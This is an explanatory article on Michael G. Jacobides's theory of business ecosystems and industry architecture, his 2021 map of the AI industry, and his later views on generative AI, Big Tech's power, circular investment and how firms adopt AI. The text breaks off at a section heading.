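# Michael G. Jacobides on AI ecosystems, Big Tech power and competition policy

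## Jacobides's theory of business ecosystems before the work on AI

Michael G. Jacobides is a Greek scholar of business strategy and a professor at London Business School. He studies how connected firms divide the work of making something and the profit from it. Much of his writing is about business ecosystems, which are groups of firms whose products depend on one another in specific ways and which coordinate without one firm owning or fully controlling the rest. A smartphone system and its app makers are the usual example. He has applied the idea to competition law since 2020 and to artificial intelligence (AI) since 2021. Both lines of work rely on concepts that he and several co-authors developed between 2006 and 2019.

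He holds the Sir Donald Gordon Chair of Entrepreneurship and Innovation. London Business School's profile, *Michael G Jacobides*, lists a first degree from Athens and a master's and doctorate from the Wharton School in Pennsylvania. He also advises companies as Lead Advisor at Evolution Ltd, a small consultancy on digital competition. The firm's publication list, *Insights that drive leadership*, mixes his research with articles for managers and includes a 2025 paper on the politics of AI regulation. His link with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a much larger consultancy, dates from about 2018. In his *Statement for Promotional Review* that October, Jacobides (2018) wrote that he was finalising an agreement with BCG and negotiating access to its data on 31 ecosystems. By 2019, Delphi Economic Forum's *Michael G. Jacobides* described him as an academic adviser to BCG, and London Business School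 still lists the role.

Jacobides has also advised a regulator. The Hellenic Competition Commission, Greece's competition authority, announced his appointment as adviser on the digital economy in November 2020, in *Digital Conference about Competition Law in Digital Economy* (2020). The post is unpaid, according to the World Economic Forum's *Michael G. Jacobides*, and London Business School gives no end date for it. The authority's president at the time was Ioannis Lianos, who later co-wrote work on competition law with him. Jacobides has therefore advised large companies on how to compete through ecosystems while advising an authority on how to police them, and his proposals on either side should be read with that in mind.

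### Who does what, and who takes what

In his early research on American mortgage banking, he asked how a market comes to exist between two steps that a single firm used to perform. Economists tended to explain the boundaries of firms by transaction costs, the costs of dealing with outsiders, and to take those costs as given. He found that mortgage banking firms that wanted to specialise in what they did well had moved the boundaries themselves, by investing in making the intermediate steps easier to trade.

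In *Benefiting from innovation*, Jacobides, Knudsen and Augier (2006) called the wider pattern an industry architecture, meaning the set of rules and roles that determine who does what in a sector and, through that, who profits. The paper revised the economist David Teece's 1986 argument that an inventor's profit depends heavily on complementary assets such as factories or sales networks. Teece's reasoning suggests that the inventor should own, or at least control, such assets. Jacobides and his co-authors described another route, in which a firm encourages many others to compete with one another in the neighbouring steps while keeping its own step hard to replace. The firm then becomes the bottleneck, the scarce part that everyone else needs, and can claim a large share of the profit without owning the rest.

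He returns most often to two cases, computers and cars. In computing, profit moved from the companies that assembled and sold the machines to the makers of microprocessors and software, above all Intel and Microsoft. In the 1990s many people expected the same to happen in cars. The car manufacturers themselves pushed for the change, taking the computer industry as their model even though its integrated manufacturers had lost power. But the shift in profit didn't happen. According to Jacobides, the car manufacturers kept most of the profit because they still certified the quality of the whole car and buyers still chose between their brands. Outsourcing had increased in both industries, so it can't alone explain where the profit went.

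He also argues that technology does not dictate these arrangements. Construction and mortgage banking differ considerably between rich countries, although the underlying work is similar. He traces the differences to local struggles between firms, whose outcomes later became part of regulations and standards. In a 2013 study with A. Kudina, he found that firms expanding abroad did better where the host country's architecture resembled the one at home.

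Jacobides and Tae (2015), in *Kingpins, Bottlenecks, and Value Dynamics Along a Sector*, examined the idea using data on the American computer industry. They split the industry into segments, such as software or microprocessors, and tracked each segment's share of the industry's total stock-market value. Segments tended to hold a larger share if they contained a "kingpin", a firm with superior capabilities, which they identified by its high market value and outsized role in research and development. A kingpin's presence was also associated with gains for its direct competitors, since the whole segment became more valuable, but inequality within those segments grew over time. A segment's sales concentration and research spending did not always predict its share.

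That last result is a problem for anyone who infers power from market share. But the evidence is weaker than the vocabulary suggests. Jacobides and Tae called the study exploratory and reported a correlation, and a segment that is growing rich for other reasons could just as well produce a kingpin. Market value is also used both to define a kingpin and to measure the outcome, so part of the correlation may come from the measure. Jacobides was less cautious in 2018, when he wrote that the study documented how kingpins "helped turn their own segments" into bottlenecks.

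Baldwin (2014) also used the term bottleneck. In *Bottlenecks, Modules and Dynamic Architectural Capabilities*, she argued that bottlenecks in large technical systems first arise as important technical problems, and that firms both create and capture value there. On her account, a firm may have earned its ownership of a bottleneck by solving a technical problem. Jacobides puts more weight on how firms shape their sector so that they own the scarce part.

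### The 2018 definition

By the mid-2010s "ecosystem" had become a fashionable word with no settled meaning. Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, used it at least 160 times in its 2014 share prospectus. Jacobides, Cennamo and Gawer (2018) found in *Towards a theory of ecosystems* that the word's frequency in the titles and abstracts of leading strategy journals had risen sevenfold in five years. Some scholars used it for a firm's whole surroundings, others for the suppliers and partners behind a particular innovation, and others for a technical platform and everything built on it.

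In their own definition, an ecosystem is a set of actors linked by complementarities, meaning that what one offers is worth more with what another offers. These links must be "multilateral" and "nongeneric", and nobody may have full hierarchical control over the group.

Jacobides and colleagues use the term "nongeneric" to distinguish ecosystems from ordinary markets. They count tea as an ordinary market. A cup of tea takes a teabag, boiling water and a cup, but any of each will do, so their makers have no reason to coordinate and the drinker can buy them separately. Coffee used to be much the same. Then Nestlé put coffee into proprietary Nespresso capsules and encouraged outside manufacturers such as Krups to build machines designed around them. This gave the coffee producer and the machine makers a stake in each other's success, and Jacobides and colleagues count the arrangement as an ecosystem.

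"Multilateral" means that the ties run between roles. Apple sets one body of rules for the role of app developer, and whoever takes the role accepts them, so Apple does not have to negotiate separately with each of its millions of developers. This works only if the product is modular, so that different firms can make the parts separately and join them at agreed points. A modular product need not be open. Apple keeps some modules for itself, opens some to chosen suppliers and opens others to nearly anyone.

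The paper then distinguishes two kinds of complementarity. In the unique kind, one item works poorly or not at all without a particular other item. The dependence may run one way, as when an app needs the phone's operating system but the operating system works without most apps. If it runs both ways, each side has to tailor itself to the other.

In the supermodular kind, more of one thing raises the value of more of the other. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts brought this idea into the study of production, and for two things that can each be high or low it comes down to one inequality:

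V(high, high) + V(low, low) > V(high, low) + V(low, high)

Here V is the value of the whole, the first entry is the number of phone users and the second the number of apps. With invented numbers:

| | Few apps | Many apps |
|---|---|---|
| Few users | 10 | 15 |
| Many users | 16 | 30 |

The left side of the inequality is 30 + 10 = 40 and the right side is 16 + 15 = 31, so the condition holds. Going from few users to many adds 6 when apps are scarce and 15 when they are plentiful. If the separate gains from more users and more apps were added together, having many of both would be worth 10 + 6 + 5 = 21. The other 9 of the 30 exists only because users and apps grew together, and the calculation does not show who gets it.

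Network effects work this way, since a product gains value as others join. The inequality doesn't show the limits of this logic. V is the value of the whole, but each participant has its own payoff, so another thousand apps may help the phone's maker without helping any existing developer. The gains can also fade as an ecosystem fills up. A single pair of products may show both kinds of complementarity. An app can't run without the operating system (unique), and a wide choice of apps makes the operating system more attractive (supermodular).

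### Why complementors stay

A firm that joins an ecosystem as a complementor, adding its own product to someone else's, usually has to spend money learning the programming tools, adapting its product and meeting the membership rules. Jacobides and colleagues treat the part of this spending that has no use elsewhere as the economic basis of the firm's attachment to the ecosystem.

Suppose a developer spends £100,000 on an app for one phone system. Only £30,000 worth of that work would carry over to a rival system, so rebuilding the app there would cost another £70,000. If the two systems are otherwise equally profitable, the first system's orchestrator, the firm that sets the rules, can charge up to about £70,000 more in fees over the app's life before the developer would gain by switching. The developer would have chosen the rival if the orchestrator had announced those fees at the start,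 before the money was spent.

Lock-in also encourages cooperation, because firms that cannot easily leave an ecosystem want it to do well. Companies in the Android ecosystem all want to beat the iPhone, even as they compete with each other over the gains. The maker of an app that runs equally well on both systems has much less reason to care which one wins. But the conditions that hold members in place also deter new ones, so the orchestrator of a young ecosystem has to work to attract complementors. Once the ecosystem dominates, complementors join without that effort, and Jacobides and colleagues expected the division of value to become more lopsided. They expected regulators to push the other way, towards interchangeable standards and free entry and exit, which is roughly where Jacobides's later work on competition law begins.

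Dominance can still end, as it did for Symbian, an operating system for early smartphones. Symbian once held 67% of its market but lost it to Android, contrary to what most models in economics and strategy would predict. The 2018 paper cites the case as a puzzle and points to research attributing the loss to Symbian's governance and organisation.

### Supply chains, integrated firms, markets and platforms

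Jacobides and colleagues do not count Toyota and its suppliers as an ecosystem, even though the suppliers have tailored themselves closely to Toyota, because Toyota decides what it will buy, from whom and at what price. Apple's App Store is an ecosystem. Apple sets the standards and the conditions of entry, but it does not decide which apps developers write or how many people download them, and it lets developers set prices within an accepted range. Phone owners also choose their own apps, whereas a car buyer gets a finished product that the manufacturer has put together.

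A vertically integrated firm goes further than Toyota and owns the successive steps, so it can coordinate them by instruction. In an open market nobody coordinates the steps or needs to, because the parts are generic. Ecosystems fall between the two. Their parts must fit each other in particular ways, but the makers keep control of their own assets and most of their own decisions.

Platforms cut across these categories. A platform is a shared technology or marketplace to which others connect, and many ecosystems have one at the centre. A marketplace that only brings buyers and sellers together, and requires no special investment from either, is not an ecosystem by itself. Jacobides and his co-authors put several online marketplaces in that group. Amazon's marketplace comes closer to an ecosystem as sellers adapt to its stocking and shipping requirements, because those adaptations are worth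 little anywhere else.

The line between an ecosystem and a supply chain is the weakest part of the scheme. Uber's drivers choose their hours but not their fares, yet Jacobides and colleagues include Uber among their examples of independent firms and people working together. They leave to later research how much more Uber would have to decide before its drivers were simply suppliers. They also say that they chose their definition of an ecosystem for its usefulness and do not offer it as the one true meaning of the word. That is fair for a theory of strategy but less suitable for law, where the outcome of a case may depend on which side of the line a company falls. Lawyers, including Lianos, have since adopted the definition.

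### The advice to managers

A year later Jacobides turned the theory into advice. Jacobides (2019), in *In the Ecosystem Economy, What's Your Strategy?*, an article in *Harvard Business Review*, argued that traditional strategy frameworks are of little help to a firm whose success depends on others in a designed ecosystem. He proposed five questions instead:

1. Can you help other firms create value? Helping others to innovate counts for as much as innovating yourself.
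2. What role should you play? Leading the ecosystem is one option, but a firm may do better sharing the lead or joining as a complementor.
3. What should the terms be? The firm in charge must settle who gets access and how exclusively partners have to commit.
4. Can your organisation adapt? Customers' needs can shift sharply, and so can partners' willingness and ability to cooperate, and the firm may have to move its resources accordingly.
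5. How many ecosystems should you manage? Some successful orchestrators run several, each covering a different part of the business and opening a different path to growth.

The third question concerns lock-in from the orchestrator's side, since stricter exclusivity ties partners in more firmly but makes them harder to recruit. Most firms in an ecosystem never get to set those terms. According to the 2018 paper, 2.3 million people worked as app developers in 2014, and complementors like them have very limited power. The useful questions for them are the second and one that the article's five headings leave out, which is how much of their investment they could take with them if the terms got worse.

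## The 2021 map of who makes and uses AI

Jacobides first applied these ideas to AI with Stefano Brusoni, a professor of technology and innovation management at ETH Zürich, and François Candelon, then global director of BCG's think tank, the BCG Henderson Institute. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of the Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* (Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon, 2021) examines who does what in AI and who profits from it. It concentrates on machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. The paper appeared in October 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its typical AI product is a search engine or a system that recommends things to buy.

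At the time, economists mostly studied how AI would affect productivity and jobs across the whole economy, while management scholars tended to study single uses, such as AI in hospitals. Neither group had mapped the firms involved.

### The evidence

The published article reports 37 interviews with senior executives and a review of 30 AI projects at BCG, but *Online Appendix 1* gives the number of interviews as 32. The appendix also lists the positions of about 30 people. The largest group worked at companies that use AI, such as H&M, DHL and Porsche. Six were leaders at BCG GAMMA, the consultancy's AI arm. Only two came from companies the paper classes as AI giants, one from Baidu and one from Google Cloud.

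The third source is a 2020 survey by BCG and MIT Sloan Management Review. According to an endnote in the article, it covered more than 3,000 firms, but BCG (2020) described the respondents as more than 3,000 managers in 29 industries and 112 countries. The survey report, *Expanding AI's Impact With Organizational Learning* (Ransbotham, Khodabandeh and colleagues, 2020), which Candelon co-wrote, thanks fifteen people whose posts match entries on the 2021 list of informants. So about half of the interviews probably came from a study of how companies get value from AI.

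The evidence is therefore better on the users of AI than on Big Tech, the subject of the paper's boldest claims. Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon concede that they could only infer Big Tech's capabilities from the products it launched. The paper also draws on BCG's client projects, which are confidential, so outsiders can't check them. BCG sells advice on adopting AI, which gives it an interest in the findings, most directly the finding that AI pays off only for firms that reorganise around it. The claims about Big Tech's dominance rest more on public information.

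### Three layers and five types of firm

The map has three layers. Enablement covers the chips, computing power and data handling that AI needs. Production is the building of AI tools and models, and consumption is their use in a product or in a firm's own operations. Nvidia led the market for AI chips, although Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon saw significant competition there.

Much of AI production relies on libraries, which are collections of ready-made code for building and training models. Google sold companies an enterprise version of its library, TensorFlow, and gave academics free access. In return, it got researchers who knew its tools and helped improve them. Facebook had its own library, PyTorch.

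Large firms have an advantage in both enablement and production. The paper quotes an estimate that training one language model may have cost $10 million, and puts the price of a very large data centre at $1 billion to $3 billion. BCG estimated that AI accounted for $5.7 billion of demand for cloud computing in 2020 and expected this to grow 43% a year through 2023, which would bring it to about $16.7 billion. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent were present in nearly every part of the two layers and also used AI heavily.

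The five types of firm differ in where they get their AI and what they do with it:

| Type | Source of its AI | What it does with the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant | Makes it | Uses it and sells it | Google |
| AI-powered operator | Makes some, buys some | Uses it in its own business | Uber |
| Creator | Buys the basics, builds on them | Sells it to clients | Accern, a no-code AI platform for finance |
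| Trader or integrator | Buys it | Resells or installs it unimproved | A translation company using Google Translate |
| Taker | Buys most of it | Uses it in its own business | A traditional company with few AI staff |

The scheme sorts firms by business model, which produces some odd results. Facebook counts as an operator, alongside Uber and Walmart, because it did not sell AI services, even though it ran one of the main AI libraries. Nvidia fits none of the five types because they cover only production and consumption. The scheme also has no obvious place for a company that builds its own general model, sells access to it and runs on rented computing power, as OpenAI came to do. Creators come closest, but by definition they depend on the giants for the basic AI.

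### The feedback loop

The central argument of the paper is that the use of AI strengthens the firms that already lead in it. Its parts are spread over several sections, but in order they run as follows:

1. People use a product, and their behaviour produces data. Google and Facebook also receive data from other companies' software that connects to theirs.
2. The firm uses the data to improve its models.
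3. Better models make for better services, such as more accurate search results, which attract more users and more complementors.
4. The firm's profits grow, and it spends them on computing power, researchers and acquisitions.
5. These improve its products further or remove possible rivals, and the loop starts again.

Takers can also feed the loop. A company without AI skills may give a tech giant access to its data in exchange for cheaper technology, which helps the company keep up but also strengthens its supplier. Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon thought the loop made AI unique among technologies of its kind. A steam engine, by contrast, does not improve by running, although its makers may learn from how people use it.

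The evidence is strongest on researchers. Between 2014 and 2018, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind hired 23 tenured or tenure-track academics, Amazon hired 17 and Microsoft 12. Google also had the most papers at the two leading machine-learning conferences of 2019. The paper also says that companies were publishing more than academics, but the ranking it cites can't establish that. In that ranking, four American universities stood between Google, in first place, and Microsoft, in sixth.

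The link from users' data to better models is less well supported. The paper bases its claim that models improve with more data on research by Kaplan and colleagues, who trained language models on web text, which a firm can collect without having any users. The loop fits search or online advertising better, because the models there learn from records of what users clicked. The link involving acquisitions was still a hypothesis, and the paper notes in an endnote that a systematic study of them would be useful.

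### Mark IIa

Economists who study innovation often start from two patterns that Joseph Schumpeter described. In Mark I, from his early work, small entrepreneurial firms introduce new ideas, become dominant and then lose their position to newer firms. In Mark II, from his later work, large firms have brought innovation into their own laboratories and remain dominant.

Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon found that AI fitted neither, and proposed a variant called Mark IIa. In this variant, large firms remain dominant, but much of the novelty comes from outside them. They attract complementors by offering them libraries, and set the terms for taking part. They also renew themselves by buying young companies, as Google did with DeepMind. Small firms therefore keep innovating without displacing the large ones.

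They thought the same technology could have supported a more open industry under other rules or another business model. In 1998 Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, wrote that advertising gave search engines mixed incentives and that a transparent, academic search engine was needed, but they later chose advertising. Loose rules let Google keep and exploit data about its users, and in the paper's account that control of data made Big Tech possible.

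Mark IIa is a useful label, but the pattern may not be new, since large drug companies have long renewed themselves by buying small biotechnology firms. The label also covers acquisitions with opposite effects: some give a young company the money and computing to develop its idea, while others, as the paper acknowledges, can neutralise a future competitor. Mark IIa describes how large firms last, but without a count of each kind of acquisition, it is unclear whether the public benefits.

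### Who gained from using AI

In 2020, more than half of the companies in the BCG and MIT survey were deploying AI, but only 11% reported significant financial benefits, according to the 2021 paper (BCG's own announcement put the figure at 10%). The share was 21% among companies that had built up infrastructure, talent and a strategy for AI. It rose to 73% among those that practised what BCG calls organisational learning, in which people and machines learn from each other at scale. The 73% figure relies on managers' reports about their own companies, and it may partly reflect that companies already profiting from AI have more reason to reorganise around it.

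The paper's academic evidence came from a 2020 draft by the economist Tania Babina and three co-authors, who used CVs and job advertisements to measure how many AI specialists American companies employed. They compared firms whose share of AI workers differed by one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely firms vary. The extra growth in sales that went with the higher share depended heavily on how large the firm had been at the start. The published version, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, revised the figures:

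| Initial size of firm | 2020 draft | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Largest third | 17.3% | 20.4% |
| Middle third | 4.3% | 18.3% |
| Smallest third | 0.0% | about zero |

In the final version, the middle third of firms by size gained nearly as much as the largest third, whereas the draft had suggested that only the largest firms gained much. Excluding the largest 5% of firms barely changed the overall result. All the firms in the 2024 analysis were publicly listed, so even the smallest third includes no small private businesses. Babina and colleagues also found that industries with more AI investment became more concentrated, which is consistent with Jacobides's view.

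But the study's main sample leaves out technology companies. Columbia Business School's *Hiring Boost* (2020) shows that the draft also focused on companies outside technology. The study is therefore evidence that larger users of AI gained more than small ones. It does not measure Big Tech's power over those users, and the 2021 paper goes beyond the study when it links the results to the idea of Big Tech firms as kingpins.

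Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon doubted that the laggards would catch up in time. They expected some of the productivity improvement to come from inefficient firms losing business to better ones. Babina and colleagues found that firms that invested in AI had grown by bringing out new products, but found no rise in their productivity. The more recent *AI, Productivity, Innovation* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026) seems more consistent with the prediction. It examined 2,600 innovative American companies from 2011 to 2021 and estimated that AI raised productivity by 8.87% at firms that adopted it, while productivity fell by 0.7% at the others.

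### The case against a general subsidy

Many economists regard AI as a general-purpose technology, which, like electricity, is useful across most of the economy and keeps improving. The standard argument for subsidising such a technology is that its benefits spread well beyond the firm that pays for it. An inventor who captures only part of the gain will invest less than would be best for society. Inventors and users may also each wait for the other to act first.

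Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon replied that this had not happened with AI. Big Tech companies had paid for it because they needed it themselves, for search, advertising and logistics. Those that rented out computing had another motive, because every new user of AI was a possible customer for their data centres. Free software libraries and communities of programmers had made coordination easier. They concluded that the state's task was "to stop too much power shifting from states to firms".

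High private spending on AI weakens part of the case for subsidy, because it shows that firms expect to profit from AI. But it reveals little about work they can't profit from. Suppose two projects each cost £10 million and would each be worth £30 million to society. A technology company can earn £12 million from the first, perhaps a better way of targeting advertisements, so it funds that project without help. It can earn only £6 million from the second, perhaps a tool for diagnosing a rare disease, so it doesn't fund it. A general subsidy would waste money on the first project. But the second still lacks a backer, however many projects like the first the company funds.

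An endnote in the 2021 paper provides evidence of such a gap. It quotes two American academics, John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li, who complained that public researchers lacked computing power and useful data and who wanted a national cloud service. Private investment in AI had built partly on the research and researchers that universities supplied. According to Babina and colleagues, universities had been doing AI research for decades before commercial interest became widespread around 2012. In their study, firms that had traditionally recruited from universities strong in AI invested more in it during the 2010s and grew faster. Babina and colleagues argue that this result is directly relevant to policies such as funding university research.

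The paper still supports an argument against subsidising AI across the board, since a government that promises to "support AI" could mean supporting Big Tech, specialist firms, users, or alternative libraries that would reduce dependence on Big Tech. Public money for university computing or independent libraries would be compatible with the paper's concern about Big Tech's power, and might even help reduce that power.

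### The United States, China and the European Union

In the United States, companies and venture capital led, and fast-growing technology firms tended to replace incumbents that failed to adapt. In China, the state assigned autonomous driving to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba and medical imaging to Tencent, and by 2019 it had extended the scheme to 15 companies. It also asked them to work with existing industries, which gave the technology companies new data and markets. Europe had no technology giants of its own, and established manufacturers such as Siemens and Renault tried to build ecosystems with little experience of doing so.

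The online appendix reports 7,154 AI start-ups in the United States and Canada, 3,844 in the EU and 827 in China. By that measure, Europe was weaker at producing large companies than at founding small ones.

Candelon, Jacobides and colleagues (2021) had already made a bolder version of the argument for a general audience in a July 2021 *Fortune* article, *China's business 'ecosystems' are helping it win the global A.I. race*. They predicted that Chinese business would race ahead because data and applications now mattered more than theory and research. They also reported that 86% of users in China trusted decisions made by AI, against 39% of Americans and 45% of Europeans. In the academic paper, however, the same percentages come from executives who were asked whether users trusted AI. The respondents came from 114 firms in China, 128 in the United States and Canada and 65 in the EU. Executives'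 guesses about their customers are weak evidence of what a population believes, and the comparison between countries relies heavily on them.

### What the paper expected next

Despite the feedback loop, Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon wrote that the entry of new firms seemed "assured", even if the top of the industry became more concentrated. Venture capital investment in AI was about $27 billion in 2019, having grown by 29% a year since 2015. Snowflake, a data company founded in 2012, had overtaken Amazon in one important product. Under Mark IIa, new entry is compatible with concentration, since many of the newcomers would be complementors or would be acquired.

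They also thought that power might move from Big Tech to ecosystems built around particular industries, with both technology companies and traditional firms as members, because industry knowledge would matter more as uses of AI became more specialised. Their best example is drug discovery, where specialists such as Recursion and Atomwise, rather than Big Tech, had pioneered new ways of working. Competing drug manufacturers had also set up a platform called MELLODDY to pool their data anonymously. Industry knowledge can earn a firm a larger share of the profit but still leave it dependent on whoever owns the computing, as these specialists were on Big Tech's infrastructure.

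Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon were sceptical of the popular prediction that AI would lead companies into new industries. In the BCG and MIT survey, 78% of companies thought they would be ready to move into new businesses because of AI, and 79% were interested in AI because they expected new competitors that used it. But the 2020 draft by Babina and her co-authors had found no statistical relation between investing in AI and moving into other industries. Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon suspected that when a technology company entered a new field, its advantage came more from customer data, existing relationships and products that lock buyers in. Even those did not guarantee success. Facebook's dating service had stumbled, and Uber had decided to sell its self-driving car division.

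## Generative AI since 2023: who holds power and who gains

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. It reached a mass public through OpenAI's ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then, Jacobides has written mostly about the firms that use the technology and much less about those that supply it.

### Jacobides on Big Tech's position

Jacobides's statements on Big Tech's hold over generative AI are scattered and mostly short. His personal website links to a 2020 article on regulating Big Tech and a 2021 paper on Apple's app ecosystem, but to no article on who controls generative AI. Evolution Ltd's longer list adds little on the subject.

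Jacobides and Ma (2024) did give a warning in *Assessing the expected impact of generative AI on the UK competitive landscape*, a May 2024 report for the Institute of Directors, a British association of company directors. They noted that few firms supplied generative AI and saw a risk that Big Tech would expand from producing it into a growing number of other industries. They made the point briefly, in a recommendation on guidance for particular sectors.

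In *The Political Economy and Geopolitics of AI Regulation*, Jacobides, Gawer and colleagues (2025) linked corporate concentration to politics. According to Evolution Ltd's summary, they counted Big Tech's lobbying power among the threats to contestability, the ability of new firms to challenge established ones. BCG's think tank collaborated on the paper.

An August 2024 article on Evolution Ltd's list argues that power over an ecosystem does not always bring profit. It gives the example of Horizon Worlds, Meta's virtual world, which had fewer than 200,000 monthly users two years after its launch. Fees of up to 47.5% on virtual goods gave creators little reason to build for it.

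Some of the stronger claims published alongside Jacobides's comments are other people's. In London Business School's *Why most leaders are still getting AI wrong*, the line about "a handful of incumbents" capturing the technology comes from the journalist, Florence Wilkinson. John Thornhill, a *Financial Times* columnist who took part in the same conversation, suggested that the big model companies might make many AI start-ups obsolete, and raised the worry that Europe was becoming a technological "vassal state" of the United States. The article quotes Jacobides himself on hype, funding and the use of AI inside firms.

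### Money before uses

Jacobides told London Business School that generative AI is "the first technology that has been funded for no other reason than people's ambition." In his account, people and firms that had grown rich in the previous wave of technology paid for it to see what it could do, and the search for uses came afterwards.

The word "first" is hard to defend, but the claim is a change from 2021. The 2021 argument against a general subsidy relied partly on Big Tech needing the AI it funded. If investors paid for generative AI without such a need, their spending is weaker evidence that its uses are worthwhile.

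Jacobides argues that, for now, the people making money are "those selling the shovels and the spades", as in a gold rush. London Business School's *How disruptive will AI really be?* applies this to Nvidia, which sells the chips, and to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. These businesses belong to the enablement layer of the 2021 map.

Jacobides also regards the valuations of some of the biggest companies in AI as circular. In a circular investment, a supplier puts money into a customer, which spends it on the supplier's products. If a chip maker invests £10 billion in an AI developer, and the developer spends £8 billion of it on chips, the chip maker reports £8 billion in sales. Both companies may look more valuable, although no outside customer has paid for anything. If outside customers never pay enough, the chip maker loses future sales and much of its investment at the same time.

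The investor Tomasz Tunguz calculates that Nvidia spent $61 billion over two years on shares in 229 start-ups and 13 public companies. It also guaranteed $164.5 billion in leases and cloud capacity. Not all of that money comes back to Nvidia as orders, so the totals are an upper limit on the amount that does.

According to London Business School, Jacobides believes that the loops between companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI will "almost certainly" trigger a correction. The quoted words are the journalist's paraphrase, and the prediction is hard to prove wrong because it doesn't include a date or size. He doesn't infer from it that the technology will fail.

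In *AI's Innocence Lost* (January 2026), Jacobides called the AI boom "the biggest freemium product demo in history". Freemium means giving away a basic product in the hope that users will later pay. He wrote that the capital committed far exceeded the value realised, and that suppliers would have to charge more. He expected cloud providers, model developers and the integrators who install AI systems to fight over business customers.

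Revenue has since grown quickly. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. The two companies pay much of that revenue to their computing suppliers.

### What company directors expect

Jacobides and Ma set out to learn which industries generative AI would change, before anyone had hard data on its effects. Between December 2023 and May 2024, their team collected 277 questionnaires and held 15 workshops with 101 people, 12 with the Institute of Directors and three with a private equity firm. The team used the early workshops to develop hypotheses for the questionnaire. In later workshops, they grouped people by their answers to find out what explained the correlations. Jacobides's consultancy, Evolution Ltd, supported the project and funded its extension from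 April to May.

Directors who thought pattern recognition important to their business saw in generative AI both a greater chance of standing out from competitors and a greater threat of substitution. The odds ratios ranged from 1.63 to 1.70. One of the report's charts presents them as "times as likely", which overstates them. If half of one group expects a large change, an odds ratio of 1.66 means that about 62% of the other group does, not the 83% that "1.66 times as likely" would imply.

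Jacobides and Ma's measure of "industry transformation" also captures less than its name suggests. It is based on a question about how important the use of generative AI would be in the respondent's industry within five years, but a technology can be important without transforming an industry. Email, for example, is important in nearly every industry, but in many of them it did not change the industry's structure.

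Proprietary data was the other strong predictor of whether directors expected AI to help their firms stand out. Any firm can pay for access to a general model, so the model alone gives no firm an edge, but a competitor can't feed it another firm's private records. One executive in educational technology said that half of all courses were made with the company's tools, which gave it data on what training worked. When Jacobides and Ma considered three kinds of knowledge together, proprietary knowledge still predicted directors' expectations, while technical expertise and unwritten know-how did not.

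Larger firms tended to rate proprietary data as more important, and Jacobides and Ma concluded from this that generative AI could widen the gap between companies. But they had asked how much such data mattered to a firm's success, not how much of it the firm had, and they let respondents decide what counted as proprietary data.

The research also suggests why AI threatens some work more than other work. Work, like a product, can be modular. AI can take over a step that has clear inputs and follows a familiar pattern, such as writing the first draft of a standard contract, without much change to the rest of the firm. Those same features make the work easier for competitors to copy. Relational work is harder to replace because the client also pays for judgement, trust and someone to hold responsible. Regulation protects some work by limiting who may offer it. In the workshops, members of regulated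 professions worried much less about new competitors than people in unregulated services such as strategy consulting did. Their protection comes from law and from clients' habits, so a better model would not necessarily remove it.

The report's evidence on whether total profit will grow is mixed. Respondents who expected the most change in their industry also expected it to become more valuable. But a firm's excitement about generative AI had no statistical association with expecting larger profit pools. Jacobides and Ma took the second result to mean that firms hoped for a larger share of the existing profit, which they can't all get. They acknowledge that respondents may have been too optimistic, or that enthusiasts may have been more willing to take part in a long study.

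In the *Forbes* article *Why Gen AI May Be Missing the Real Target*, Jacobides (2025) disputes the common assumption that a firm is at risk if AI can do its tasks. The article draws on 18 months of work with more than 300 executives and directors. Executives who believed their firm offered something AI did not replicate felt protected, even where the firm's tasks were exposed to AI.

Evolution Ltd's *What Are Generative AI's Competitive Implications?*, a study that had reached 531 British directors by March 2026, reports that their expectations differed markedly within the same sub-sector and stayed stable between 2024 and 2026. AI models improved enormously over those two years, so the stable expectations probably reflect how directors see their own firms more than what AI can do to those firms.

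None of these surveys measures an effect on profits, prices or market shares, and reports of actual results differ greatly from their findings. ESCP, a European business school, cites a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, of whom 89% reported no effect of AI on labour productivity over the previous three years. Those are also executives' own reports, but they concern the past. *Generative AI and the Architecture of Knowledge Work*, a September 2026 study on Evolution Ltd's list, comes closer to observing behaviour. It tracks 626 firms' websites from 2017 to 2025 and includes 33 interviews. However, websites show how firms present themselves, which can change well before their business does.

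### Redesigning the work

Jacobides's advice to managers follows from this distinction between tasks and firms. In September 2023, Jacobides (2023) listed three limits on the technology in *GenAI Will Change the World*: it depended on modular business structures, it made firms' output more alike, and it did poorly on problems that needed judgement. The evidence for the third was an experiment in which consultants using AI did worse on business problems with right and wrong answers. That experiment used 2023 models, so it is a poor guide to those of 2026. The second limit has lasted better, because competitors can still rent the same model.

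Jacobides often compares AI with the electrification of factories. Many owners first replaced their one large steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The larger gains came when they put small motors at each stage of production and rearranged the work around them. "The problem is, we don't want to rethink the entire process," he told London Business School. In his view, most companies are still adding AI to their existing processes, with software development an early exception. At another event he called AI "rumour rather than reality" for most organisations he knew. Clare Mortimer of Deloitte, a fellow panellist, cited a study in which 84% of organisations had not looked at their fundamental processes when planning for AI, according to London Business School's *How can you use AI to redefine competitive advantage?*.

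Ibarra and Jacobides (2025), in *5 Critical Skills Leaders Need in the Age of AI*, turned the argument into a list for *Harvard Business Review*. They say leaders should build varied networks, redesign workflows and structures, organise how people and AI share decisions, coach their teams and experiment with the tools themselves.

The 2024 survey gives this advice some support. Nearly all firms used generative AI to cut costs, but those that reported a high impact were also more likely to seek new revenue with it, and they used it regularly. But firms that were already doing well may have had more money and patience for new products. Size may also matter less than the survey suggested. A January 2025 *Fortune* article on Evolution Ltd's list reports that 46% of large companies had reached a middle or high level of maturity in generative AI, against 28% of mid-sized ones, but says the mid-sized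 firms are likely to catch up because they have fewer layers of management.

### Software companies and the new control points
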